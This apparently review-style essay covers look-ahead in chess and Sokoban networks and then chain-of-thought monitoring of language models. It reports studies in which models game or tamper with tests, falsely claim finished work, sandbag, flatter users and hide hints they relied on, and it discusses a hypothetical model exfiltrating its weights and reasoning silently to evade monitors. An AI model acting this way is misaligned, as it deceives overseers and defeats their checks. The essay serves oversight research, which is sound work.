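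In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Apart from this square, the changed square and the landing square of the first move, the square with the largest effect in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. The changed square mattered most in early layers, the third move's landing square in middle layers, and the first move's landing square at the end.

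In a transformer, information moves from h4 to g6 through attention heads, components that copy information between tokens. In each forward pass, a head here computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which set how much each square draws from every square, including itself. The team patched the heads one at a time and found that the twelfth head in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had a much larger average effect than the rest.

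They then set one attention weight in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million that the whole network computes in a forward pass. This weight controls how much the first move's landing square draws on information from the third move's landing square. In more than 10% of puzzles, the change lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

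Other heads seem to compute what a future move would achieve. Their weights match how a particular piece moves, and the researchers identified 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with longer lines, the researchers stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of that move's landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of those puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

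Finally, the team trained a probe to read the third move itself. They modeled it on L12H12, which compares the activations on pairs of squares:

`P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y( h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_{t₁} + c )`

Here t₁ and t₃ are the landing squares of the first and third moves, h_y denotes the activations on square y, and U, V and c are learned. The softmax turns the scores for all 64 squares into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe found the right square 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right 15% of the time on a network with random weights, so the information comes from Leela's training. The 92% applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line. A probe would probably do worse on ordinary positions.

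These experiments make it hard to argue that the network uses only how the board currently looks. But the experiments follow only one line of play in each puzzle, and search involves comparing several.

### Longer lines and competing lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. The probes were less accurate for later moves. For the seventh move, their accuracy was low but above that of probes on a random network, and Cruz suggests that this move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

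The mechanism was also more specialized than the first results suggested. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 mattered most in puzzles like the knight sacrifice, where the first two moves share a square and the third lands elsewhere. It mattered much less in other three-move puzzles, and when all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 also had more influence in lines that end in checkmate, while a neighboring head, L12H17, had more influence in long lines that don't end in checkmate. The same square patterns recurred at moves three, five and seven, which suggests that the network reuses some of its machinery for moves at different distances ahead.

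To test whether Leela uses more than one line of play, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, to which the network gave roughly equal probability. Patching the landing square of the third move in B's line often made the network more likely to choose A. Part of this increase is arithmetic, since the probabilities add up to one and whatever weakens B strengthens A. But the effect of B's later move shows that the network was using the continuations of both lines within one forward pass. The experiment does not show whether the network compares the lines anywhere before the final scores, and Cruz acknowledges that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

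### Breaking the network into readable features

Jenner's team and Cruz knew what they were looking for. A broader approach is to break the activations into many small parts, called features, and see what each responds to. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) was an early attempt to do this with Leela. A classifier using the features separated good continuations from bad ones only slightly better than guessing, and Poupart chose the example features by hand.

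Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, went much further with a newer Leela network, BT4. In a transformer, attention alternates with feed-forward layers, which process each square separately. The team trained a substitute for each feed-forward layer in two steps:

`z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)`

`ŷ = W_D z + b_D`

The input x is the activations on one square. TopK keeps the K largest entries of z and sets the others to zero, and ŷ approximates the original layer's output. Because only a few entries are active at a time, each one tends to respond to something specific. A similar substitute breaks the attention heads into parts.

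Some features have simple meanings, such as one that is active exactly where the opponent has a knight. Others are more tactical, such as one for squares where the player's own queen or rook can give check. The researchers' written rule for that feature was right only 64.5% of the times the feature was active. Three chess players rated how consistent the features were from 1 to 5. The feed-forward features averaged 4.15 and the attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's ordinary neurons.

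The team traced the features behind each candidate move by removing features and observing the effect. In their main example, White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Several of the features behind the queen move represent the White bishop's control of h7, and another marks squares covered by Black's rook. The rook feature was correctly inactive on h7, which the rook doesn't defend. When the researchers copied the feature to h7, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%.

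They then traced the checkmate's low rating to a white pawn on g2 that has nothing to do with the checkmate. Removing the feature that detects this pawn raised the checkmate's probability to 90.6%, and taking the pawn off the board raised it to 91.7%. The close match suggests that the feature accounts for nearly all of the pawn's influence. They conclude that the network had given too much weight to defense.

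On average, a position's top two moves shared roughly 13 of the 100 features that most influenced each move, an overlap of 7% of the combined set. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was 1.6%. The network seems to assess its candidate moves largely in parallel, through separate sets of features, whereas a tree search visits them one after another.

### Solutions found and then overridden

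In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found thousands of failures like the missed checkmate in the network that Jenner's team had studied. They fed the activations from each layer straight into the network's final stage, which converts activations into move probabilities. This showed which move the network would have played if it had stopped at that layer.

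In general, more layers meant better play. In a tournament between these cut-down policies, the one from layer 10 reached an Elo rating of 1,082, the one from the next-to-last layer 1,670 and the full network 2,268. But in some puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, an earlier layer chose the winning move and the full network did not. Using selection rules close to those of Jenner's team, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

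The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. In 97% of cases, the network's own value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

To check whether the look-ahead had failed in these positions, the researchers repeated the earlier experiments on them and got similar results. The third move's landing square had an outsized effect in the middle layers, and a probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In one forgotten puzzle, a checkmate in two, the network gave the winning move a probability of 5.8%. Setting the single weight in L12H12 to zero reduced this to 1.0%, a drop of 1.79 in log odds. In a solved puzzle, a drop that size would count as strong evidence that look-ahead was behind the choice, but here the network chose another move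 even though the look-ahead was working.

The two findings are compatible because patching measures one part's contribution to a move's score rather than the total score. Each layer adds to the activations on a square, and the final score depends on all of these additions. Look-ahead can contribute a great deal to a sacrifice while a later layer contributes even more to a quiet alternative. Jenner's experiments measured the contribution from look-ahead. To predict the move, a researcher would need the total for every legal move, including contributions from parts nobody has explained. Jenner's team had also kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so in their data the look-ahead and the chosen move always agreed.

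Much of the reversal happens very late. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still on top after the last attention step and lost its place only in the last feed-forward layer. To find out what the late layers favor, Sandmann and colleagues used hand-written measures of king safety and threats from an old version of Stockfish. For each measure c and layer ℓ they computed

`Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(s′) − c(s)]`

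where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives move m, and s and s′ are the positions before and after it. The result is the average change in the measure if the network played from that layer. Early and middle layers favored attacking moves, while late layers increasingly favored moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

The researchers then shifted the activations in the next-to-last layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before. These results support but don't prove their explanation that a learned preference for safety overrides the look-ahead. With the same shift, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no solution to override. Chess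 puzzles often reward a sacrifice, so a push toward aggressive play should help with many of them for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

When the team ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the training target did not cause the failures. Positions like these are probably so rare in self-play that the network had little chance to learn the exception. The network's caution is useful elsewhere, and the last layer, which causes many of these failures, also adds about 600 Elo in normal games.

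Leela's look-ahead is better evidence of what the network can work out than of what it will do. In the forgotten puzzles, an overseer who used a reliable reading of the look-ahead to predict the next move would expect a sacrifice, but the network would play something else. An overseer who watched only the moves would wrongly conclude that the network couldn't find the checkmate.

### A Sokoban agent with no search to copy

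Leela learned from the results of a search, so its look-ahead could be an imitation of that search. Sokoban is a cleaner test. The player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push may make a level unsolvable.

Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent in 2019. It learns from rewards alone, with no search program and no built-in model of how the game works. The usual version has three layers, which run three times for every step the agent takes. It keeps its activations from one step to the next. These form a grid that matches the board, with 32 memory values for each square in each layer.

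Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to answer two questions about each square. From which direction will the agent next step onto it, and in which direction will it next push a box off it? The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never, and the researchers got the correct labels by letting the agent finish the level. A probe computes a score for each answer k,

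`l_k = w_k · g`

where g is the 32 values at that square and w_k is a learned vector. With only 160 adjustable numbers, a probe has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. These probes were far more accurate than similar ones that read the board directly. When the researchers drew all the answers as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

Adding one of these vectors, w_k, to the activations at a square can change the plan by pushing the agent toward answer k there. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the "never" vector along the short route and an arrow vector at the start of the long route, and counted a success when the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors.

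| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | With random vectors | Box takes long route | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes' vectors clearly have more effect than random ones, although the results for random vectors varied widely from run to run. The levels were also simple and made for the experiment. The researchers used 25 designs of each type, which they rotated and reflected.

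In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on standard levels that need long plans. Their probe for box directions correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Editing the activations to redirect a box worked in 49.3% of cases on average, or 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. Many of the failures were edits that would have pushed a box where it would get stuck. Edits to the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the looser count. The box plan therefore seems to drive behavior much more than the plan for the agent's steps.

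### How the Sokoban plan forms

Bush and colleagues watched the arrows change while the agent computed. Paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. This resembles parallel bidirectional search, in which a program explores from the start and the goal at once until the two searches meet. Sometimes a path did not work and a longer one replaced it. The researchers saw this by looking at examples, so they could describe the process but not explain what in the network produced it.

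Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found much of the mechanism in the network's weights. The network has 32 values for each square, and a channel is one of those values viewed across the whole board. Many of the channels they examined represent a direction. For example, if a "right" channel is high on a square, a box on that square will later move right.

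The plan starts when the network reads the board and slightly raises the activation in these channels next to boxes and targets. Small tables of weights, called plan extension kernels, then pass the activation from square to square. Some extend a path forward from a box, and others extend it backward from a target. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. Walls produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along the path, erasing its last few steps. This is a form of backtracking, because another route can then take over. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

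The researchers tested this account by erasing what the network's channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing this information from 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing it from the 37 other channels reduced the share by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and its long paths were unstable on larger ones. Using their account, the researchers multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, which allowed the agent to solve a 40 × 40 level.

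In this case, knowing the mechanism did help predict behavior. One likely reason is that the researchers had traced how the plan leads to the action. They identified the channels that select the next move from the plan, and editing those channels changed the agent's action in about 99% of cases. Nobody has a comparable account of Leela's last layers, where the look-ahead gets overruled.

### Extra time, pacing and the question of search

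If the agent builds its plan gradually, more computation should improve it. Researchers test this with "thinking steps", in which they show the agent the same board repeatedly before letting it move. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that six thinking steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%, although the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. In the levels that the agent could solve only with thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them. Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps and found that the plan in its activations increasingly matched its later behavior over those steps. The plan and the benefit from extra time also appeared together during training.

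The agent had found its own way to get this thinking time. Early in a level, it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles. The plan improved about 60% faster per step during a cycle than at comparable moments outside one. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. When the team trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still, those agents replaced many of their walking steps with waiting. An overseer who saw only the agent's moves would mistake the circling for a fault, but the probes show that the agent is still forming its plan.

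It is less clear whether this amounts to search. The 2024 paper defines search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best, and it concludes with low confidence that the agent doesn't do this. The researchers could not find a value for each plan in the activations. Extra time also wasn't most useful on the levels where A*, a standard search program, had to examine the most positions.

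The 2025 paper complicates that conclusion. In a level with two equally good routes, Taufeeque and colleagues found both in the activations at once, until one suppressed the other, so the network does hold alternatives and select between them. But the strength of a path doesn't measure how much reward it would earn. The agent loses 0.1 in reward with each step, and the path channels don't represent that penalty at all. The network usually selects short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. A search program has a line of code that defines its objective, but the agent has no counterpart to it. Its preference for short routes comes from the timing of the computation, and the researchers had to analyze the weights to find it.

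### What the results depended on

All of these studies had advantages that researchers seldom have. The rules of chess and Sokoban are fixed and known, so a "future move" has an exact meaning and the correct label for a probe is known. The researchers could change one piece on a board and know precisely what they had changed. They also knew what kinds of algorithm to look for, because people have written chess programs and puzzle solvers for decades.

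The board layout also made information easier to find. Leela has separate activations for each square, and the Sokoban agent's activations form a map of the level. Jenner's team could therefore guess that information about a rook move to h4 would be in the activations for h4. Without this layout, they would have had to search all of the network's activations.

Finally, the researchers had an independent source of right answers. Lichess supplied the best line for each puzzle, a weaker network helped to remove the easy ones, and Leela's own search showed what the policy network should have played. The researchers could identify the forgotten puzzles as mistakes only because they already knew the solutions. An overseer of a system whose decisions people cannot check might see one layer override another without knowing which was right.

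The work took little computing power. Jenner's experiments took about a day in total on a fast graphics processor, and Cruz's took two days on a consumer graphics card. The main limit was the time people needed to interpret what they found. Taufeeque's team inspected all 96 of the Sokoban network's memory channels by hand and could not label 21 of them, even though the network has only 1.29 million parameters. In the much larger BT4, the features in a single layer are numbered past 16,000, and Lin and colleagues list written rules for 21 features. They report that language models still struggle to interpret the features reliably, even when given the board and the squares where a feature is active.

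Much of this work has to be done only once for each network. After someone has labeled the path channels, a program can read the Sokoban agent's plan at every step with almost no extra computation, before the agent acts on it. A newly trained network needs new labels, but they may be easier to produce. Taufeeque's team trained four more agents of the same design, labeled their channels with a simple automatic method, and found the same kinds of channels and kernels in each.

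## Written reasoning as evidence of how a language model decides

A chess network's look-ahead is encoded in its activations, and researchers needed the layout of the board to find it. A reasoning model writes what looks like its plan in ordinary language before it answers, so an overseer can read it immediately. How much the text reveals about the model's decision depends on what the model needs the text for.

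### Why hard tasks need written steps

Each layer of a transformer works on the results of the layers below it, so a model with 60 layers can run at most 60 layers of dependent computation in one forward pass. A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit, because it only adds computation that runs in parallel. When the model writes a token, that token enters the next pass at the bottom layer, where the model can build on it. Over 100 written tokens, a chain of dependent steps can run through as many as 6,000 layers.

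When a language model multiplies two six-digit numbers, the final sum depends on partial products, which depend on carries. The model can write down each intermediate number and use it in the next step. Later passes can also use activations saved from earlier tokens, but this information only moves upward through the layers, so it can't replace a written token.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* bases its argument for monitoring on the chain of thought's role as the model's working memory, which means that on a sufficiently hard task some of the reasoning has to be in the text. The paper adds that people can, by default, understand that text. The design does not guarantee this, since a model could give words private meanings, but training on human writing leaves models with a strong tendency to use words as people do.

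Models also tend to write out steps that they could have done silently. The paper treats this habit as useful but less dependable, because further training could remove it, for instance by penalizing long reasoning. The need to write is harder to train away. For example, a model trying to copy its own weights out of a company unnoticed would probably have to write out a long plan, which a monitor could read.

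The paper describes gaps in this argument. Some serious harms may require little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. Even on a hard task, a model needs to write out only some of its reasoning, so it could write out the difficult but innocent part and do the incriminating part in its activations.

### How the text differs from a search tree

A language model's chain of thought can include its reasons and aims, which a search tree can't. The tree in the worked position, for example, didn't show why the network rated move C poorly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* cites models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning when they misbehaved. Another model wrote that it was transferring money because a website had told it to, which would alert a monitor to an attack through the website's text.

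A search tree is more firmly connected to the decision than a chain of thought is. AlphaZero chooses a move based on its visit count, following a published rule. No such rule connects a chain of thought to the answer. When a model writes its answer, it can draw on its reasoning, but also on the original prompt and habits learned in training. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which researchers cut the reasoning short or put errors into it, and the answers often stayed the same.

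Gaps are also easier to see in a search tree than in a chain of thought. An overseer who finds a single visit under C knows the program hardly examined it. If a chain of thought doesn't mention a patient's age, the overseer can't tell whether the model ignored age or used it without mentioning it.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the answer. OpenAI's researchers argue that an overseer doesn't need a fully faithful one. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication and skips writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Its text is not fully faithful, but a monitor that also knows 2 × 2 = 4 can easily follow it.

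Faithful reasoning can also be useless to a particular monitor. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the December 2025 paper behind that release, Guan, Wang and colleagues describe a model that reasons faithfully in French for a monitor that can't interpret French. They measure monitorability by how accurately a monitor predicts a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether the model cheated, so it depends on both the model and the monitor. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore uses separate measures for whether a hint changed a model's answers and whether a monitor detected this.

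The paper scores monitors by multiplying two rates:

`g-mean² = TPR × TNR`

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. The name comes from the geometric mean of the two rates, which the researchers squared to penalize failures more heavily. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

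More familiar scores, such as accuracy and F1, would not allow a fair comparison between models, because models misbehave at different rates. If a model cheats in 1% of its runs, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate. The F1 score, which combines the share of cheating caught with the share of alarms that are correct, also depends on how often the model cheats. A monitor that flags 99% of cheating runs and passes 99% of the others has an F1 score of 0.99 when half the runs involve cheating, but 0.66 when 1% do. Its g-mean² score is 0.98 in both cases.

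The drawback of this stability is that an operator cannot tell from g-mean² how many alarms will be false. If one run in 1,000 involves cheating, the same monitor will raise about ten false alarms for every real one. Guan and colleagues report, without giving figures, that false alarms have not been a big obstacle when OpenAI monitors its own staff's use of its coding agent.

### Three kinds of test

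OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. To score a monitor, the researchers determine the right verdict in three ways, none of which relies on the chain of thought.

Outcome-property tests use behavior that can be proved from the result. One sets a coding task that requires a running time no program can achieve. If the model's code passes the task's tests anyway, the model must have tampered with them, and the monitor should report it. Another gives the model broken tools and checks whether it falsely reports that it finished the job.

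Process tests use problems that have only a few known solutions. In one, the model has to calculate a muon's speed from its lifetime and the distance it travels. Physicists listed three ways to solve it, using the Lorentz factor, the invariance of the spacetime interval, or time dilation together with hyperbolic identities. If the model got the speed right, the monitor should find one of these methods in its reasoning. A wrong answer doesn't rule them out, since the model may have used one and made an arithmetic mistake. These tests therefore have no reliable negatives, and the researchers set the true negative rate to 1.

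Researchers use intervention tests to study why a model gave its answer. They pose the same question with and without an added element, such as a patient's own guess at the diagnosis, and a monitor has to judge whether that element influenced the model. Nobody can tell from a single run, because the model might have given the same answer anyway. By comparing many runs, though, the researchers can work out the minimum share that the element influenced.

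In their example, a model guesses among four options, so it picks a given one 25% of the time. When the prompt hints at that option, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, which brings the total to 85%. The share of those answers that must be due to the hint is at least

`R = (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 0.71`

A monitor gets full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least 71% of the hinted answers, and half marks if it flags half that many. This scoring is lenient. In the example, the hint caused 94% of the hinted answers (0.80/0.85), though an experimenter couldn't know that. A monitor could therefore miss a quarter of the answers the hint caused and still get full marks.

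With few samples, the original method could also count chance differences between the two conditions as real effects. OpenAI corrected this when it released part of the suite in April 2026. In one test of sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, the model had appeared to become less monitorable during training because it had largely stopped sandbagging, leaving the monitor almost nothing to find. The corrected code uses 18 of every 30 samples to test for an effect and the remaining 12 to compute the score. Other developers have since adopted the tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses them to compare a model called Beam with the similarly sized GLM-5.3-Flash, and finds the two equal on the process tests.

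### Reading the reasoning and reading the actions

For most results, the monitor was GPT-5 Thinking at a high effort setting. Guan and colleagues gave it the actions and final answer, the chain of thought alone, or all three. With only the actions and final answer, its performance was middling. With only the chain of thought, it did much better at every effort setting, although it could not see the behavior it was supposed to predict. It usually did best with all three. Exceptions occurred in OpenAI's own training runs, where the final response contained text apparently written to get a high score from the model that assigned rewards, and this text also misled the monitor.

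The averages include some poor results. In one test, models judged whether the writer of a real anecdote had behaved badly, and the monitor seldom detected when a model was siding with the user to please them. Some false reports about broken tools also left no sign in the reasoning, and the researchers suggest that such a simple lie needs no reasoning. In the other outcome tests, the only missed cases the researchers found seemed to be mislabeled.

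Monitorability rose with the length of the reasoning. This suggested supplementing a short chain of thought by asking the model afterward whether it used the hint or did anything "sketchy", and showing the monitor its reasoning about those questions. The extra reasoning improved the scores, especially when the original was short. The model's answers helped less than the reasoning before them.

The researchers also checked whether the suite would detect a loss of monitorability. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its chain of thought got shorter, then in places became only filler such as the word "Weasel", and its scores fell sharply. They trained another model to avoid three specific topics, including cheating on tests. Only one of the 13 evaluations showed a drop, which was small, so a narrower suite could easily have missed it.

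All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have been better at reading the reasoning of other OpenAI models. The results are also a year old, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) now predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improve.

### Large models thinking briefly and small models thinking longer

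A larger model does more computation per token, so more of its reasoning can happen in its activations. A developer who needs a certain level of ability might therefore do better with a smaller model that thinks for longer. But small models may use written reasoning less well, so the outcome wasn't obvious in advance.

OpenAI trained a family of models with pretraining compute that varied by a factor of about 100. It then trained each one with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran every model at many effort settings and compared the models at settings where they got about the same share of test questions right.

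In general, a small model at high reasoning effort was easier to monitor than an equally capable large model at low effort. But the small model needs more computation per answer, and the large model would be somewhat more capable if it used that same computation to reason for longer. OpenAI calls the extra computation and the lost ability a "monitorability tax".

The evidence for this trade-off is weak. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model did not fit the trend. The ability tests covered the same subjects as the training, so the small models might compare less well on unfamiliar work. The comparison also leaves out waiting time, which matters when a monitor or a user needs the result quickly.

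### Planted hints

Before OpenAI built its suite, researchers had mostly studied written reasoning by putting a hint in a question and checking whether the model mentioned using it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that such hints changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) extended this test to models trained to reason, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. These models also often left out hints they had used, and in some tests they mentioned them only about a quarter of the time.

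In the largest study of this kind, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 498 exam questions with misleading hints to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Some hints cited a professor's opinion, while others quoted a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. For these cases, Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint.

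| Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in 9,222 cases, and the answer left it out in 63% of those. A monitor that could read only the answers would have seen the hint mentioned in about a third of all cases, compared with 88% for a monitor that could read the reasoning. In the remaining 11.8% of cases, neither text mentioned the hint.

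Much of the difference comes from answers that consist of a single letter. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that A was correct, noted that the answer key listed C, and decided on C. Its answer was just "C", which leaves out the hint but doesn't disguise it. Other answers were misleading. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged in its reasoning that diabetes makes infection more likely, which supported one option, then chose the hinted option and made up a medical explanation for it. GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its reasoning that it would avoid saying the hinted answer was false.

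Young's percentages are rough. Words such as "source" and "pattern" can turn up in reasoning that has nothing to do with a hint, and a model can refer to a hint in words that were not on the list. There was no comparison run, so some of the 10,506 cases may be ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint. The results also depend heavily on the method. In a companion paper, *Lie to Me* (2026), a language model judged the full reasoning and rated the professor hints as the least faithfully reported, although the keyword count had found models more open about those hints than about any others.

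### Hints that take work to follow

Following a simple hint takes almost no computation, so these experiments test whether models tend to write down their reasoning, not whether they have to. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind added hints that a model can follow only by working something out, such as a rule in modular arithmetic that gives the suggested option. The Gemini models they tested rarely followed these hints without writing out the work.

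Dhoot and colleagues repeated the test on 11 models from six families. For each model, they chose 60 science questions that it could usually answer without a hint. They measured how often it gave the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, then subtracted how often it gave that answer when there was no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points to 38, the figure for GPT-5.5. For hints that took work to use, it fell close to zero in most models and to 5 points in GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the harder hints but nearly always said so.

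The result fits the argument that hard steps have to appear in the text. Another possible explanation is that a model becomes less willing to use a suspicious hint when it has to reason through it.

Which tasks are hard also varies between models. The team compared how well each model decoded the hints with and without written reasoning. When the hint was a multi-digit multiplication, written reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. A developer therefore can't use tests of one model to show that another needs to write out a dangerous plan.

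Most models wrote out their working even when they could have decoded the hint silently. For every combination of model and hint type, the rate of following the hint without mentioning it was at most 30%. However, nobody had asked the models to hide anything, and the researchers warn that models trained against a monitor might not remain this open.

### Influences that hard reasoning can leave out

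A model may need to write out its reasoning to solve a problem and still leave out something that shaped its solution. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) shows this with medical diagnosis. In one task, the model Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. The researchers kept only the cases in which it had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning first, so it could not have settled on the answer beforehand and then made up a justification.

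They then removed one fact at a time, sampled the model's reasoning at least 1,000 times with and without it, and applied the formula for R. The patient's sex contributed to at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" to at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either as a factor, even when it repeated the patient's details at the start.

To test whether the model took these facts into account only after finishing its written reasoning, the researchers took reasoning produced without the fact, stopped where the model had settled on an answer, and inserted the fact without changing anything the model had written. This produced only about 7% of the usual effect for sex and 14% for thyroxine. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the reasoning itself, perhaps by biasing many small steps. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*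 (2025) reports something similar for planted hints, which influenced the answer through text that never mentioned them.

Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the behavior to be detected itself requires many consecutive steps of reasoning. Using the arithmetic hints probably does, but a patient's sex can affect a diagnosis without being mentioned in the written reasoning. On this view, a monitor is more likely to catch a plan to sabotage a company's code than a prejudice that slightly affects every judgment. The diagnosis experiments covered only harmless behavior in models of up to 31 billion parameters, so the claim about sabotage is an extrapolation.

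### How an incomplete record can still help

A monitor can use written reasoning to detect misbehavior without knowing the whole cause of a decision, as long as the text contains something that is more common when the model misbehaves than when it doesn't. For example, if a model writes "Let's hack", a monitor has reason to stop it, even if the text leaves out everything that led to that decision.

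Suppose a model cheats on 10% of a certain kind of task, and the monitor catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work. Out of 1,000 runs, it flags 80 that involve cheating and 90 that don't, so a flag raises the probability of cheating from 10% to 47%, which is enough to justify holding the work for a closer look. Of the 830 runs it clears, 20 involve cheating, so clearing a run lowers the probability to 2.4%.

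How much a cleared run should reassure a developer depends on the 80% figure, which the developer has to measure for the behavior in question. If the behavior leaves as little trace in the text as the patient's sex did, the monitor will flag it no more often than it flags honest work, and a cleared run will leave the probability unchanged at 10%.

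## Training a language model to answer without its written steps

A monitor can read a chain of thought only if the model writes one. Developers have a commercial reason to omit it, because every written token requires a forward pass and keeps the user waiting. They can distill written reasoning into a model that answers directly, much as AlphaZero's training distills tree search into a network.

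Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, point to a second incentive, which is that competitors can't train their own models on reasoning that a company's model never writes out. The three researchers expect developers to optimize future models for unwritten computation.

### Keeping the answers and discarding the reasoning

The simplest method comes from Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. They had Llama-2-70B-chat answer questions by a slow method, usually several times each. They kept a question only if the answers agreed, either across repeated samples or after a change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of the options. They then discarded the reasoning and trained the same model on the questions and answers alone, without checking the answers against a key.

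The team tried four slow methods. In Rephrase and Respond, the model restates the question before answering it. In System 2 Attention, it first rewrites the prompt to remove opinions and irrelevant material. In Branch-Solve-Merge, it judges which of two replies is better by listing criteria, scoring the replies on each and combining the scores. The fourth method was ordinary chain of thought.

| Slow method | Task | Direct answers before | Slow method | Direct answers after |
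|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond | Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Rephrase and Respond | Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| System 2 Attention | Trivia with a biasing opinion in the prompt | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | Agreeing with human judges | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Chain of thought | Grade-school mathematics | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

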